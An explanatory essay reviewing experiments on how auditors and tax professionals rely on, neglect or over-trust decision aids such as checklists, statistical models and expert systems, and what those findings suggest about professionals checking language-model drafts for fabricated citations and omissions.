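# What Auditor Decision-Aid Experiments Predict About Human Review of AI Output

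## What were audit decision aids, and why compare them with language models?

An audit decision aid is an explicit procedure that helps an auditor reach a judgment. It can be a paper checklist or a computer program with thousands of rules. Accounting firms built and bought many of these aids from the 1980s on, and accounting researchers began to run controlled experiments on the people who used them. These experiments tested whether auditors and tax professionals followed an aid when it was right and noticed when it was wrong. Other experiments measured how well auditors find mistakes in a colleague's work. The same professions now use language models, programs that write text in reply to a request, and somebody has to check their output. The older experiments may help predict how well that checking will go.

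### Audits, workpapers and tax positions

A company's managers prepare its financial statements. In an audit, an independent accountant examines those statements and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. For companies listed in the United States, the general rules are in *AS 1000*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates their auditors. The auditor must obtain "reasonable assurance" that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material, roughly, if it is large enough to matter to an investor.

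Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance but not certainty, so an audit requires many judgments about how much evidence is enough. Auditors must decide how many invoices to inspect, how likely fraud is, whether customers will pay what they owe, and whether the company will survive another year. Most of the aids in the experiments addressed a question of this kind.

Junior staff on an audit team do much of the detailed testing and write it up in workpapers, which record the work done, the evidence obtained and the conclusion drawn. The person who does the work is called the preparer, and the person who checks it, usually someone more senior, is called the reviewer. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires workpapers to be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to follow the work and see who did it, who reviewed it and when. Workpapers must also include any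 significant information that contradicts the final conclusion. The PCAOB's *AS 1201* requires the reviewer to judge whether the team did and documented the work, whether the tests achieved their purpose and whether the results support the conclusion. The partner in charge can delegate much of this review but keeps primary responsibility for the audit.

In an invented example, a junior auditor writes to 40 customers to ask whether they owe the amounts in the company's books. The junior records 37 confirmations and 3 differences, explains the differences, and concludes that the total is fair. The senior who reviews this work can send for the letters, but starts from the junior's record of them. The review involves two fairly separate jobs, deciding whether the conclusion follows from what is on the page and noticing whether anything that should be there is missing.

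Tax professionals, by contrast, judge whether the law supports a position that a client wants to take on a tax return. Under eCFR's *§ 1.6662-4 Substantial understatement of income tax*, part of the US federal tax regulations, a taxpayer who substantially understates income tax can owe a penalty of 20 percent of the resulting underpayment. One way to avoid the penalty is to have "substantial authority" for the position. Authority includes statutes, regulations, court cases and official rulings, but not a tax adviser's opinion. The professional has to weigh all the relevant authorities, and the weight of those supporting the position must be substantial in relation to the weight of those against it. A ruling on materially different facts carries little weight, and one that merely states a conclusion usually carries less than one that gives the reasoning for it.

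The substantial authority standard is stricter than "reasonable basis" and looser than "more likely than not", which requires a better than 50 percent chance that the position would be upheld. Two opposed positions on the same item can both have substantial authority, so a tax question may have no single right answer. This makes tax judgments harder to score in an experiment than bankruptcy predictions, which can be checked against whether the company went bankrupt.

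### Four families of aid

Auditors cannot inspect every item in a warehouse, so they must decide how many to sample. A common formula divides the recorded value of the stock by the largest misstatement the auditor could tolerate, then multiplies by a factor that rises with the assurance needed. For example, if the stock is recorded at $2 million, the tolerable misstatement is $100,000 and the factor is 3, the formula gives a sample of 60 items. The arithmetic is simple, but the auditor must use judgment to set the tolerable misstatement and the assurance needed. Kachelmeier and Messier used a sample-size formula of this general type in a 1990 experiment on supplies inventory.

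In their simplest form, checklists leave users to combine the evidence themselves. The standard example is the red-flag questionnaire, a list of circumstances that may point to fraud by management. *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision to Use* (Hayes, 2006), a dissertation that reviews the experiments, gives two typical flags: heavy pressure on executives to meet budgets and a progressive decline in the quality of earnings. An auditor who has ticked five flags out of thirty knows what to worry about but has no rule for turning five ticks into a level of risk. Some experimenters added such a rule, which makes the checklist more like a formula.

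A statistical model supplies the weight for each factor. Its builder uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with the outcome, then applies those weights to new cases. In a 1997 experiment on management fraud, Eining and colleagues gave one group of auditors a logit model, which converts a weighted sum of factors into a probability. Other groups did the same task with a checklist, an expert system or no aid.

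Expert systems were the most ambitious of the four, and in the 1980s people called them artificial intelligence. The AICPA's *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1987), a guide from the professional body of American accountants, describes how they worked. Engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as rules of the form "if this condition holds, take that action". A program called the inference engine matched the user's answers to the rules. The conclusion of one rule became the condition of the next, until the chain reached a recommendation. Many systems could also display the reason for a question or a conclusion. The guide explicitly describes an expert system as an adviser to the people who make decisions, not as a decision maker.

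Its main example is ExperTAX, which the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand built from the knowledge of more than thirty senior tax and audit professionals. The system contained over three thousand rules, facts and frames (structured records, such as a question with its possible answers). It replaced a paper questionnaire that audit staff filled in at the client's office, often without thinking much about why the tax specialists wanted the information. Once the user had answered that the client held inventory, ExperTAX displayed a question about whether the client counted items such as real estate or office supplies as inventory for tax purposes. A window below the question showed an explanation that a company may treat these as inventory in its own books but not for tax, with citations to a court case, a ruling and a regulation.

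The AICPA listed several benefits it expected from the technology. Firms could keep an expert's knowledge after the expert retired and use it in offices that had no such expert. Junior staff could handle harder tasks. Different teams would also do the same task in the same way, which the AICPA thought might be among the biggest gains because it helps quality control. Three years later, in a paper in Srivastava's *Auditing Symposium X* (1990), McCarthy, Denna and Gal saw firms using the technology both to automate clerical work and low-level judgment and to get more use out of scarce expertise.

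Fraud detection was another reason to use decision aids. Most auditors rarely encounter fraud, so they have little chance to learn from experience, a point Hayes takes from a survey of audit partners published by Loebbecke and colleagues in 1989. An aid also leaves a paper trail, which may help a firm defend its work in court.

Connell describes a 1986 survey, sent to more than 600 firms in the UK, the US and Canada, that found growing activity in expert systems, with the US ahead. But only 189 firms replied, and firms with a system were probably more likely to answer, so the survey may overstate how far the systems had spread. The AICPA wrote a year later that few serious systems were in daily use for professional services. Checklists and formulas were far more common, and much of the experimental evidence is about these simpler aids.

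### How an experiment runs

In a typical experiment, the researcher gives each participant a case, which is a few pages about a company's accounts, its industry and perhaps its managers. The participant makes a first judgment, for example that the company will survive the next year. The researcher then shows the aid's output, which may agree or disagree, and the participant makes a final judgment. The researcher compares that judgment with the true answer, which is known because the case comes from a real company that later failed or survived, or from a bond that a rating agency had already graded. When no such outcome exists, researchers often use the consensus of a panel of experts, which is a weaker standard.

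To learn what causes people to use an aid well or badly, the researcher randomly assigns participants to groups and changes one thing between them. For example, one group might have to explain its answers in writing while the other does not. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would produce, the requirement to explain is the likely cause.

Some researchers skip the first judgment and compare people who have the aid with people who don't, as Pincus did with the red-flag questionnaire in 1989. This comparison shows whether the aid changes results on average, but not which participants changed their minds or on which cases.

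Several well-known experiments used students rather than auditors. Hayes argues that auditors would be less likely to rely on an aid just to save effort, because they face heavier consequences and their professional code forbids them to subordinate their judgment to others. This argument about incentives is plausible, but it does not replace a test on working auditors.

The experiments study reliance, which is how far a person's final judgment follows the aid's output. When the judgment is a number, reliance can be measured by how far the person moves toward the aid's figure. If an auditor first puts the risk of fraud at 20 percent, sees 60 percent from the aid and settles on 30, the judgment has moved a quarter of the way. Reliance can be negative when people try to outsmart the aid and move away from its figure.

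Relying more on an aid is better only if its advice is good. Over-reliance means following an aid when it is wrong and the person could have known it was wrong. Under-reliance means overriding or ignoring an aid when following it would have been more accurate. Appropriate reliance, which nearly all designers of these aids want, means following the aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

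### Appropriate reliance in numbers

An aid can be better than its users and still often be wrong, so they have to decide when to follow its advice. The AICPA gives the example of MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s. In tests on blood infections and meningitis, its prescriptions were correct in 65 percent of cases, while the human experts ranged from 42.5 to 62.5 percent.

Suppose an auditor has to predict, yes or no, whether each of 100 companies will fail within a year. The aid is right in 80 cases, and the auditor, working alone, is right in 65. Suppose also that the auditor is equally accurate on the cases the aid gets right and the cases it gets wrong. (Real people may not be, since a hard case tends to be hard for everyone.) Then both are right in 52 cases, only the aid in 28, only the auditor in 13, and neither in 7.

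Suppose the auditor's final judgments follow a share *r* of the right advice and a share *w* of the wrong advice. With only two possible answers, overriding wrong advice always gives the right one, so the number of correct final judgments is 80*r* + 20(1 − *w*).

| What the auditor does | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct final judgments (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
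| Never looks at the aid | 52 | 7 | 65 |
| Always follows the aid | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Overrides often | 64 | 8 | 76 |
| Overrides seldom and selectively | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Switches to the aid's answer only when it is right | 80 | 7 | 93 |

The auditor who often overrides the aid catches 12 of its 20 mistakes, while the selective auditor catches 10. But the frequent overrider also rejects 16 pieces of good advice, and so finishes ten points behind the selective auditor and does worse than the aid alone. Because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, auditors can beat this aid only if they override wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they override right advice. The required ratio rises with the aid's accuracy, and for an aid that is right in 95 cases of 100 it is nineteen.

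In the top row, an auditor who never looks at the aid still agrees with it by coincidence in 59 cases, 52 right and 7 wrong. According to Hayes, researchers have usually measured reliance by agreement with the aid or, indirectly, by accuracy. Agreement alone exaggerates reliance because it includes auditors who had already reached the same answer. Recording first judgments lets researchers separate those auditors from the ones who changed their answers to match the aid. In the bottom row, an auditor who reconsiders only when the aid disagrees will never revisit the 7 cases in which both made the same mistake, and so cannot get more than 93 cases right.

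### The language model as aid and as preparer

Two kinds of error in a language model's output matter most for checking. Fabrication is content that has no basis in any source. For example, a model asked to support a deduction might cite a Tax Court decision that no court ever issued, complete with party names, a year and a page number. Fabricated citations have already appeared in accounting firms' reports. Omission is the absence of relevant content. A model might summarise three genuine decisions that favour the deduction and leave out a fourth that went the other way. Each sentence of that summary may be accurate, but the summary is still inadequate because substantial authority also depends on the contrary cases.

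The comparison with audit research has two parts. In the first, the model is an aid that recommends. An auditor asks whether a client has set aside enough for bad debts, gets the answer no from the model, and accepts or rejects it. AUDITOR, an early expert system in the survey by McCarthy, Denna and Gal, addressed the same question in the mid-1980s by adding up weighted factors. The experiments on reliance and the arithmetic above apply most directly to this kind of use.

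In the second part, the model prepares a draft and the professional reviews it, much as a senior reviews a junior's workpaper. A reviewer who approves a draft memo of forty statements has in effect accepted all forty, including any they only glanced at. In the relevant experiments, researchers plant mistakes, known as seeded errors, in a set of workpapers and count how many the reviewers find. The comparison is loose in both parts because a model writes new prose for each request, while a formula or an expert system drew on content that specialists had fixed in advance.

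Many requests require the professional both to judge a recommendation and to review a draft. A tax memo, for example, ends by recommending a tax position, and the rest of the memo is a draft that needs review. A tax adviser can be right to accept the recommendation and still send the client a citation to a made-up case.

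## Why did auditors set aside aids that were more accurate than they were?

Professionals have often left good decision aids unused. Sieck and Arkes (2005) describe several cases in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*. Only 2 of 91 auditors in a bond-rating task consistently used a formula that combined three financial ratios. Emergency doctors had an accurate formula for spotting one kind of heart disease, but once its use became optional they applied it to only 2.8 percent of patients. Among American emergency physicians, 96 percent knew of a simple rule for diagnosing ankle fractures, but only 31 percent said they used it always or most of the time.

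There are three main explanations. People may trust their own skill too much, they may distrust an aid whose rule they cannot check, or they may be put off by the aid's known error rate even when their own is higher. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, but several of the best-known experiments did not distinguish among them.

### Confidence in one's own skill

The idea that confident people neglect aids goes back to *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986). In the study, 42 students took a quiz about baseball and then picked which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 seasons. They saw each player's batting average, home runs and runs batted in, and his team's place in the standings. The researchers told them that always choosing the player whose team finished highest would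 give the right answer about 75 percent of the time.

Students who knew more about baseball were more confident, relied on this rule less and picked fewer winners than students who did badly in the quiz.

In the other experiment of the pair, 226 students used a simple rule to judge whether other students had graduated with honours. According to Hayes, payment for performance made people rely on the rule less. The best results came from students who received no payment and from students whom the researchers had warned about abandoning the rule. The others changed strategy more often. (Ashton in 1990 and Boatsman and colleagues in 1997 found that pressure could lower auditors' reliance too.)

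Whitecotton (Behavioral Research in Accounting, 1996) asked 40 financial analysts and 35 students to forecast company earnings with the help of a statistical model. Participants rated their confidence after a few practice forecasts, before the real task. The more confident they were, the less they relied on the model. General experience of the task made no difference to reliance, but people who had used decision aids before relied on the model more. Neither kind of experience was related to confidence, so confidence was not simply a stand-in for seniority.

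Both results are correlations, as Sieck and Arkes point out. Confident people may also differ from others in a way that makes them less willing to use aids, such as disliking statistics. To test whether confidence is the cause, a researcher has to lower people's confidence and see whether they use the aid more.

Sieck and Arkes tried this with students who played lawyers and predicted whether prospective jurors would let a terminally ill patient end his or her own life. The students had five facts about each juror: age, political party, drinking, religious attendance and views on premarital sex. An equation using the same five facts was right on 77 percent of the cases used to build it and 74 percent of new ones.

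Making people less confident was hard. In the first experiment, some participants learned the correct answer after each of 120 cases but remained as overconfident as the rest. In the second, with 148 paid participants, a graph comparing confidence with accuracy also failed to reduce overconfidence. In the third, with 75 students, the researchers made the graph harder to ignore. After a first round without the equation, participants in the feedback group had to recall their average confidence and their percentage correct, and work out how far to adjust their confidence. Both groups then judged new jurors and could click to see the equation's prediction.

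| | No feedback | Feedback on overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the equation's prediction | 48% of cases | 68% of cases |
| Final choice matched the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Final choice was correct | 64% | 68% |

This design best separates confidence from the other explanations. Both groups had the same equation and the same description of its accuracy, and neither had seen the equation when the feedback arrived. The groups differed in how good people thought they were. But the feedback group still ignored the equation in about a third of cases, so overconfidence explains at most part of why people set it aside. The participants were also psychology students with no professional reputation to protect.

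Hayes tested working auditors and got a different result. At one firm's training session, 132 audit seniors assessed the fraud risk of a confectionery company with a 14-item checklist that scored the risk as a percentage. The seniors then rated their own confidence and the checklist's usefulness, and moved on to a paper company, where using the checklist was optional. Their confidence had no detectable relation to whether they intended to use it (p = 0.780, where researchers usually look for 0.05 or less). Perceived usefulness predicted that intention very well.

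Auditors' ratings of the checklist's usefulness and their intention to use it correlated at 0.891, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The two scales may largely have measured the same attitude, because one of the statements on the intention scale was that the auditor liked working with the aid. Perceived usefulness correlated much more weakly, at 0.318, with how close auditors' final answers came to the checklist's result. About 90 percent of the auditors used the checklist, so there were few refusals to explain.

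The checklist is also flawed because its points add up to 31, so an auditor who ticked every item would arrive at a 155 percent likelihood of fraud. Hayes did not test its accuracy on companies with known outcomes, so could not say whether the auditors who found it useful were right. The experiment does cast some doubt on whether the confidence effect carries over from students and analysts to auditors. But Hayes measured usefulness rather than varying it, so the experiment does not prove that usefulness has a causal role either.

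### A rule the user can check

In 1998, Davis gave 206 auditors a going-concern task, which meant judging whether a company would survive another year. Some had a statistical model, and others had a checklist with a rule for combining the ticked items. Hayes reports that the checklist's result influenced the auditors who had it to some extent, while those with the model appeared to ignore it. Davis argued that auditors found the checklist more credible because they could verify how it reached its answer more easily than they could with the model.

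That is plausible, but the two aids differed in other ways. An auditor who fills in a checklist uses some of her own judgment about the case, and may accept the result because it is partly hers. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar effect in 2001, when 61 master's students relied more on a bond-rating model if they had taken part in developing it. Eining and colleagues, however, got better results from auditors with a logit model than from auditors with a checklist, although their checklist had no rule for combining the items.

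Brown and Jones ran a cleaner test in 1998. They asked 116 students to choose a computer system for a client with the help of a simple scoring program, and showed some of them its formula. Seeing the formula did not change how much students relied on the program, but they relied on it less as the task became more complex.

So being able to see the rule was not enough to make these students follow it. But the formula gave every attribute the same weight, and people may feel little need to check something so simple. A better test for auditors would give them all the same statistical model and explain it to only half of them, in terms they could verify. Davis's result shows that auditors preferred one kind of aid to another, but without such a test, being able to check the rule is only one possible reason.

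### A known error rate

Kaplan and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of knowing an aid's error rate. In their first experiment, 91 auditors used a statistical model to predict bond ratings, and the researchers told only some of them how accurate it was. Those auditors relied on the model less. The groups differed in whether they had this information, so general confidence in their own skill or a dislike of formulas cannot explain the difference in reliance.

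An aid's accuracy rate can count against it, because an auditor who hears that a model is right 80 percent of the time also hears that one rating in five will be wrong, and she can't tell which. Sieck and Arkes report a similar explanation from Yates and colleagues. A diagnostic aid may be right in 87 percent of cases and the unaided doctor in 74 percent, but this doesn't show the doctor whether today's patient is one of those the aid gets right and the doctor gets wrong. Doctors who think about one patient at a time may never find the average persuasive.

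Each mistake people discover can have the same effect. Arkes and colleagues suggested that people who learn the correct answer after every case tend to change strategy after getting one wrong. Even the best available rule will sometimes be wrong in an uncertain task, so people can end up dropping it for no good reason.

People can also reject an informative aid because they notice its faults. *Decision-aids for non-expert decision makers* (2020) reports an experiment in which an aid's suggestions were biased but no less informative, because users could in principle correct for the bias. Users noticed it and often disagreed with the aid, but they did not correct for the bias.

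It is less clear that Kaplan's auditors made a mistake. Someone who had assumed the model was nearly perfect should rely on it less after learning that it isn't. The experiment shows that giving people an accuracy figure can lower their reliance on a model, so a firm that publishes one to encourage its staff to use the model may discourage them.

### The same advice from an AI system

All of these explanations could apply to advice that doesn't come from a machine, such as the baseball rule, which was a single sentence. Another possible explanation is algorithm aversion, in which people give advice less weight because it comes from a machine than they would give the same advice from a person.

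In *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), auditors evaluated a complex estimate by a client's management and received evidence that contradicted it. The evidence came from a human specialist for some auditors and from their own firm's AI system for others. Those who received the AI evidence proposed smaller adjustments to the client's figure. Suppose a client values a patent at $20 million and the contrary evidence points to $14 million. An auditor might ask for a $4 million reduction if that evidence came from a specialist, but only $2 million if it came from the AI system.

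The effect was stronger when management had built its estimate from relatively objective inputs, where auditors might be expected to trust a computer most. Doubts about whether a machine can make subjective judgments therefore don't fully explain the effect.

The comparison shows that auditors treated the two sources unequally, but not which source they weighted correctly. They may have trusted the human specialist too much. Even so, smaller adjustments leave the accounts closer to what management wanted, and an auditor's job is to challenge management's figures.

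Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, suspect that auditors use the source of evidence as a mental shortcut, mainly when they are not thinking hard about the evidence itself. A firm's description of its system also matters. In a study by Ulla and Commerford, the description of an algorithm's adaptability influenced how much people relied on it (Gies College of Business, 2025).

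In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) propose a more personal cause. Audit firms now tell their staff to acquire digital skills. Experienced auditors who lack them may feel that their expertise is losing value, and may discount AI-supported advice to protect themselves.

The researchers ran two experiments with experienced auditors from firms in the Netherlands. Participants first ranked their professional skills, generally placing analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about the importance of their strongest skills, and others about the importance of their weakest. As far as the auditors knew, this exercise had nothing to do with the case that followed, according to Moone's *Study* (2026), a university news report on the research.

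In that case, management had used an aggressive discount rate (the rate that converts future cash flows into a value today). A valuation specialist told every auditor that the rate was aggressive. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in every version of the case, but the specialist had relied heavily on AI in some versions and much less in others.

Auditors who had just written about their weakest skills gave the AI-heavy advice less weight, thought the specialist less competent, and were more willing to accept management's aggressive estimate. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice. The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their commute. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-heavy advice more weight than this group did.

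This is compatible with the work on confidence because the two findings concern different beliefs. Sieck and Arkes got students to use an equation more by showing them that they were wrong more often than they thought at the same task the equation performed. Peecher and colleagues got auditors to accept advice more by reminding them of what they did well, which made them think about their worth as professionals but taught them nothing about their accuracy on discount rates. A person can be secure in her profession and still modest about a particular judgment, and these results suggest that this combination favours the use of a good aid.

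Neither account includes figures for the effect, so its size is hard to judge. The adviser was also a human specialist who had used AI. An auditor might react more or less strongly to a memo that comes directly from a language model, because there is no colleague whose competence she can doubt or trust.

Financial executives, by contrast, showed no aversion to AI. Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie with 115 executives, about 62 percent of whom were chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. Each valued a patent for a fictitious company after seeing the auditor's estimate. The researchers varied whether the company used human specialists or AI for its own reporting, and whether the auditor's estimate came from a human or an AI system.

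Executives whose fictitious company used only human specialists found the AI figure almost as reasonable as the human one. Those whose company itself used AI found the AI figure more reasonable and moved nearly 20 percent closer to it than to the human figure, a difference of about $1 million in the patent's value.

This does not fit a general reluctance to accept advice from AI, though it need not conflict with the results for auditors. The executives were being audited, so an AI auditor does not threaten their own expertise as it might threaten an auditor's. Their greater acceptance in companies that used AI also fits Whitecotton's finding that people with prior experience of decision aids relied on them more. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla describe the lower reliance on algorithms as highly dependent on context in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*,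 which seems right.

### When the user knows something the aid does not

Some of these people may have had good reasons to reject the aid. Suppose a bankruptcy model uses three financial ratios, and the auditor knows that the client's parent company guaranteed all its debts last week. The model can't take the guarantee into account. If it predicts failure, the auditor should override it, and an experimenter would be wrong to count the override as under-reliance.

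The baseball experiment is a fair test of this objection because the students had three statistics for each player that the rule lacked, along with whatever they remembered about the sport. The students who knew most about baseball should have gained most from overriding the rule, but they did worse than the others.

In the first experiment by Sieck and Arkes, participants had no information beyond the five facts that the equation also used. Those with access to the equation disagreed with it in about 20 percent of cases. Afterwards, one group estimated that they had been right in 61 percent of these disagreements and the other estimated 49 percent, but participants had actually been right in about a quarter.

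The equation was right in about three quarters of all cases. These averages imply that participants departed from its right and wrong answers equally often, about one time in five. Because the equation was right more often than wrong, these departures lowered their score to about 65 percent correct, some ten points below the equation. Participants opened the equation's prediction in fewer than half of the cases, so they made many of these departures without having seen it, but their own judgment still added nothing that the equation had missed.

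Private information cannot explain the newer AI results either, because random assignment spreads it evenly across the groups. In the experiments by Peecher and colleagues, the discounting disappeared when auditors first spent a few minutes writing about their strongest skills. A cautious auditor might have sound reasons to give less weight to AI than to a specialist, such as its opaque reasoning, but the writing exercise would not have weakened those reasons.

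The objection is strongest outside the laboratory. Experimenters usually give the participant and the aid much the same facts, while a real auditor has also met the client's managers and read last year's file. A language model works from the information it is given, so its user will often have relevant facts that it lacks. Users can easily defend overriding the model for that reason if they can name the missing fact. A general feeling of knowing better is a much weaker reason, since the baseball experts presumably had it too.

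This evidence predicts that some professionals who check a language model's text will reject sound conclusions, most often when a conclusion contradicts their own view on a task they believe they do well. It gives little reason to expect that they will mainly reject the passages that are fabricated or incomplete.

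## When did people follow an aid that was wrong, and what did it do to their skill?

In most of the experiments where people neglected an aid, the aid was better than the person using it. Other researchers gave people a faulty aid to see whether they would notice the fault and work around it, and many didn't. Some also tested what people had learned by the end, because someone who lets an aid do the work may never learn to tell when it is wrong.

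### A tax worksheet with a known gap

Glover, Prawitt and Spilker (1997), in *The Influence of Decision Aids on User Behavior*, asked 44 students to calculate how much tax a taxpayer owed. Some had a computerised worksheet and the others had no aid. The worksheet broke the job into fixed steps, and a student could fill it in without thinking about the underlying tax rules. It also left out some features of the task that affected the answer, and the students knew it was incomplete.

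Suppose a tax worksheet adds up a family's income, subtracts the deductions and applies the tax rates, but has no line for a childcare credit. A student who knows about the gap can still use the worksheet for most of the calculation. But whenever a family pays for childcare, she has to remember the credit, work it out by hand and subtract it from the worksheet's figure.

Hayes reports that students with the worksheet relied on it even when its tax figure was badly wrong. They also learned less from the task than students who worked without it.

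The students knew that the worksheet had gaps, so ignorance can't fully excuse their reliance on it. In the bond-rating experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, auditors who learned how accurate a model was relied on it less. The results may differ because Kaplan's auditors could replace the model's rating with their own in a moment, while a student who distrusted the worksheet had to do a tax calculation. Telling people about an aid's limits may make them trust it less without getting them to do the extra work.

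Glover and colleagues argue that inexperienced people can work through an aided task mechanically, filling in each step without thinking about the judgment involved. If so, poor learning and reliance on a wrong aid could reinforce each other, since a student who hasn't learned how the tax works will struggle to see where the worksheet is wrong. The experiment does not establish that link, and its students had no client or supervisor to worry about. The learning result still matters to firms, because juniors become experienced professionals mainly by learning on the job.

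### Where the saved effort goes

Todd and Benbasat studied the appeal of saving effort in a series of experiments published between 1991 and 1994. Participants chose an apartment, some of them with a computer program that made apartments easier to compare. The program let users consider more facts about each apartment for the same effort. According to Hayes, the 56 students in the 1992 experiment used no more information when they had the program. They used it to reduce their work, and so they learned less about the task.

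That counts against the hope that people will use the time an aid saves them to check its output, though it may be a sensible way to choose a hypothetical apartment.

Tax students showed a similar pattern. In *Tax software versus paper return* (2008), students prepared an American tax return from given facts, and those who used paper forms reported more mental effort than those who used software. These self-reports may not match how hard the students worked.

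Rose (2002) found in *The effects of cognitive load on decision aid users* that mental load interferes with learning from an aid. People who had not learned the complex method that a problem needed used a simpler one that gave the wrong answer. Even a student who works hard at an aided task can therefore understand it poorly if operating the aid takes up the attention that learning requires.

### An answer that colleagues will accept

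Swinney (1999), in *Consideration of the social context of auditors' reliance on expert system output*, gave 29 practising auditors the output of an expert system for evaluating loan-loss reserves, the amounts a bank sets aside for loans that customers may not repay. The auditors relied on the output too much, and relied on it more when it was negative than when it was positive.

Swinney's explanation is that auditors have to answer to others in their firm, so they look for a judgment those people will accept. An expert system contains the knowledge of experts, which makes its output easy to defend. Accounting firms are also cautious, so a negative answer is easier to defend than a positive one.

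This asymmetry limits some of the damage. A wrong negative answer about a reserve may lead the auditor to do unnecessary work or argue needlessly with the client, while a wrong approval may leave investors relying on a bank's accounts that hide large losses. But an auditor who accepts a negative answer because it is safe has still not checked whether it is right. The experiment had only 29 participants, so it is weak evidence about how common this behaviour is.

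### An aid that stops being right

An aid can be accurate when a firm adopts it and become wrong later. Briggs (2004), in *An Examination of Decision Aid Reliance in a Dynamic Environment*, recreated this in a laboratory. Participants repeatedly predicted a manufacturer's overhead (indirect costs such as rent and power) with advice from a computerised aid. Partway through, conditions changed and the aid's advice became inaccurate.

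People relied on the aid while it was right and tended to keep relying on it after it became wrong. Feedback increased useful reliance and reduced over-reliance. The timing of the advice mattered too. Briggs found no evidence that confidence in the task affected reliance. This agrees with Hayes's result for auditors but not with the results for baseball fans and financial analysts.

People with the aid also took longer over the task. This does not fit easily with the simple explanation that people use an aid to save effort, although they may have spent the extra time reading and comparing the advice. Time on a task is a poor measure of how much someone thinks about the problem itself.

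In *Decision-aids for non-expert decision makers*, the people who noticed an aid's bias but did not correct for it did not improve, even after seeing the correct outcomes over repeated trials. Bias of this kind can arise when designers leave out a variable or when a firm uses an aid in circumstances it was not built for. Other participants, who had an unbiased aid, agreed with it strongly and did better at first, but then got worse.

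Complacency could explain the decline, but so could misguided attempts to improve on an aid that was already good. To correct the biased aid, participants had to know in which direction and by how much the missing variable would change the answer, and they were not experts.

### The theory of technology dominance

In 1998 Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance to predict when a computer aid will take over a professional's judgment, and with what effects. They wanted to explain why the large accounting firms, which had promoted expert systems in the 1980s, had almost entirely abandoned them a decade later. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) restate the theory and add to it in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, a working paper that a journal published in 2023.

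The theory begins with four conditions that affect reliance: experience, task complexity, familiarity with the aid, and cognitive fit. Beginners have no method of their own, so they rely on the aid almost by default, and they rely on it less as they gain some experience. The other conditions become important once people have a fair amount of experience. These people rely on an aid more when the task is complex enough to strain them, when they know the aid from use or training, and when it works through the problem much as they would expect an expert to. Arnold and Sutton called this last condition cognitive fit. Sutton and colleagues renamed it cognitive congruence, because experienced users know which method seems right to them but not always which method is best.

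The theory also predicts how reliance affects the decision. Suppose a first-year auditor uses an expert system to judge whether a client will survive the year. One of its questions is whether the bank is likely to renew the client's loan. The auditor has never seen a bank refuse, so she answers yes, and the system reports a low risk of failure. Her answer may be wrong, and she has no way to judge the system's result.

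A partner using the same system might question the loan and notice that the answer doesn't fit the client's cash position. The theory predicts that relying on the system will improve users' decisions when they are about as expert as it is. Arnold and Sutton had in mind an "electronic colleague" that exchanges views with the user, with neither simply taking over.

The theory predicts that people will lose skill over the years. Experienced people will forget how to do work the system does for them, and new people will never learn it. If most members of the profession learn from the same systems, fewer of them may develop new ideas, and the profession's knowledge may grow more slowly.

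To explain how this happens, Sutton and colleagues propose in the extension that novices put more effort into operating the system than into the underlying problem, draw on superficial knowledge, and overestimate what they know. Novices also become prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of searching for evidence. They may then act on wrong advice without checking it, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

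Experts may gradually develop the same weaknesses as novices. If a system lets them opt out of cases they trust it to handle, they may opt out more and more often and fall out of practice. Much of this reasoning comes from research on cockpit alarms and internet searches, and Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether it applies to professional decision aids.

### How well the theory predicts reliance

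Sutton and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Hampton as the only one to test all four conditions at once. The results strongly supported three of them, but the experiment could not test familiarity because every participant claimed to know the aid well. In a 2010 study by Jensen and colleagues, novices relied on an aid much more than experts did. The experts relied on it somewhat but did not look at the information about how it worked, although the theory predicts that they would care about its method.

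Some of the experiments on neglected aids also bear on the theory. Whitecotton's result for people who had used aids before supports the familiarity condition, but the lack of any effect from general experience fits the theory less well. Brown and Jones found that people relied on the aid less on complex tasks, which contradicts the original theory's prediction that everyone would rely on it more. Sutton and colleagues now limit this prediction to users with at least moderate experience, so the students' results no longer contradict it.

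*The Role of Complexity within Intelligent Decision Aids on User Reliance* (Williams, 2020) used records of more than 4,900 transactions at an organisation whose staff worked with an intelligent decision aid. Staff relied less on the aid's advice when its method was more complex. Sutton and colleagues count this study as strong support for the theory, and suggest that the aid's complexity could be a proxy for the task's complexity. If so, the result would contradict the theory, which predicts that experienced users rely more on an aid when the task is complex. It makes more sense to treat the two kinds of complexity separately, because a hard task gives people a reason to want help, while a complicated aid may be hard to understand.

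The evidence supports the predictions about novices better. Arnold and colleagues found in 2004 that a system for insolvency work made novices' judgments more biased but reduced bias among experienced partners, directors and managers, so the system's quality alone can't explain the result. Masselli and colleagues found in 2002 that novices using tax software overreacted to its prompts about compliance risks, while more experienced people took the prompts into account without overreacting. In Seow's 2011 experiment, novices given more guidance by a system for assessing a company's internal controls missed more of the weaknesses that the system did not mention.

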